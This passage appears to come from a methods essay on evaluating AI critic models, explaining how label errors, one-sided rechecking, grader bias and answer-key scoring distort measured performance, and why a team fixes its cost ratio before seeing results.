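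Label errors distort measurements most for the rarer class. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are flawed, and the labels also mark 2% of the good items, about 20, as flawed. A perfect critic would reject only the 10 flawed items, so its measured catch rate would be 10 of the 30 items labeled flawed, or 33%. Rechecking only the items where the critic and label disagree can only raise the critic's score, because the errors they share stay uncorrected. A fair recheck also includes some items on which they agree.

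The grader may also make different errors with and without the critic. In Crayton, a prompt expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the automatic scorer, but by 2.3 points according to a separate model's labels for the same answers. Similarly, a grader that reads revised answers more easily than first ones could make a critic appear helpful when it isn't.

Sometimes a correct label doesn't measure what the user needs. Of the 105 answers that Gupta and colleagues' system certified, 87.6% matched the answer key, but an outside model accepted only 61–68% of the supporting arguments. No person checked those arguments, so some of the gap may come from the outside model's mistakes. Even so, a user who needs only the answer would count the system's errors differently from one who needs a valid proof.

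No measurement supplies the cost ratio, so the team has to choose it. The team should state its ratio before it sees the results, because afterwards it could choose one that favours the critic it already prefers. It should also publish the break-even point, as Chen and colleagues did with their fifteen-to-one example, so that others can apply their own ratios. The people who bear the errors should also have a say, including, in the shop, the customer who loses a refund because of a wrong reply.
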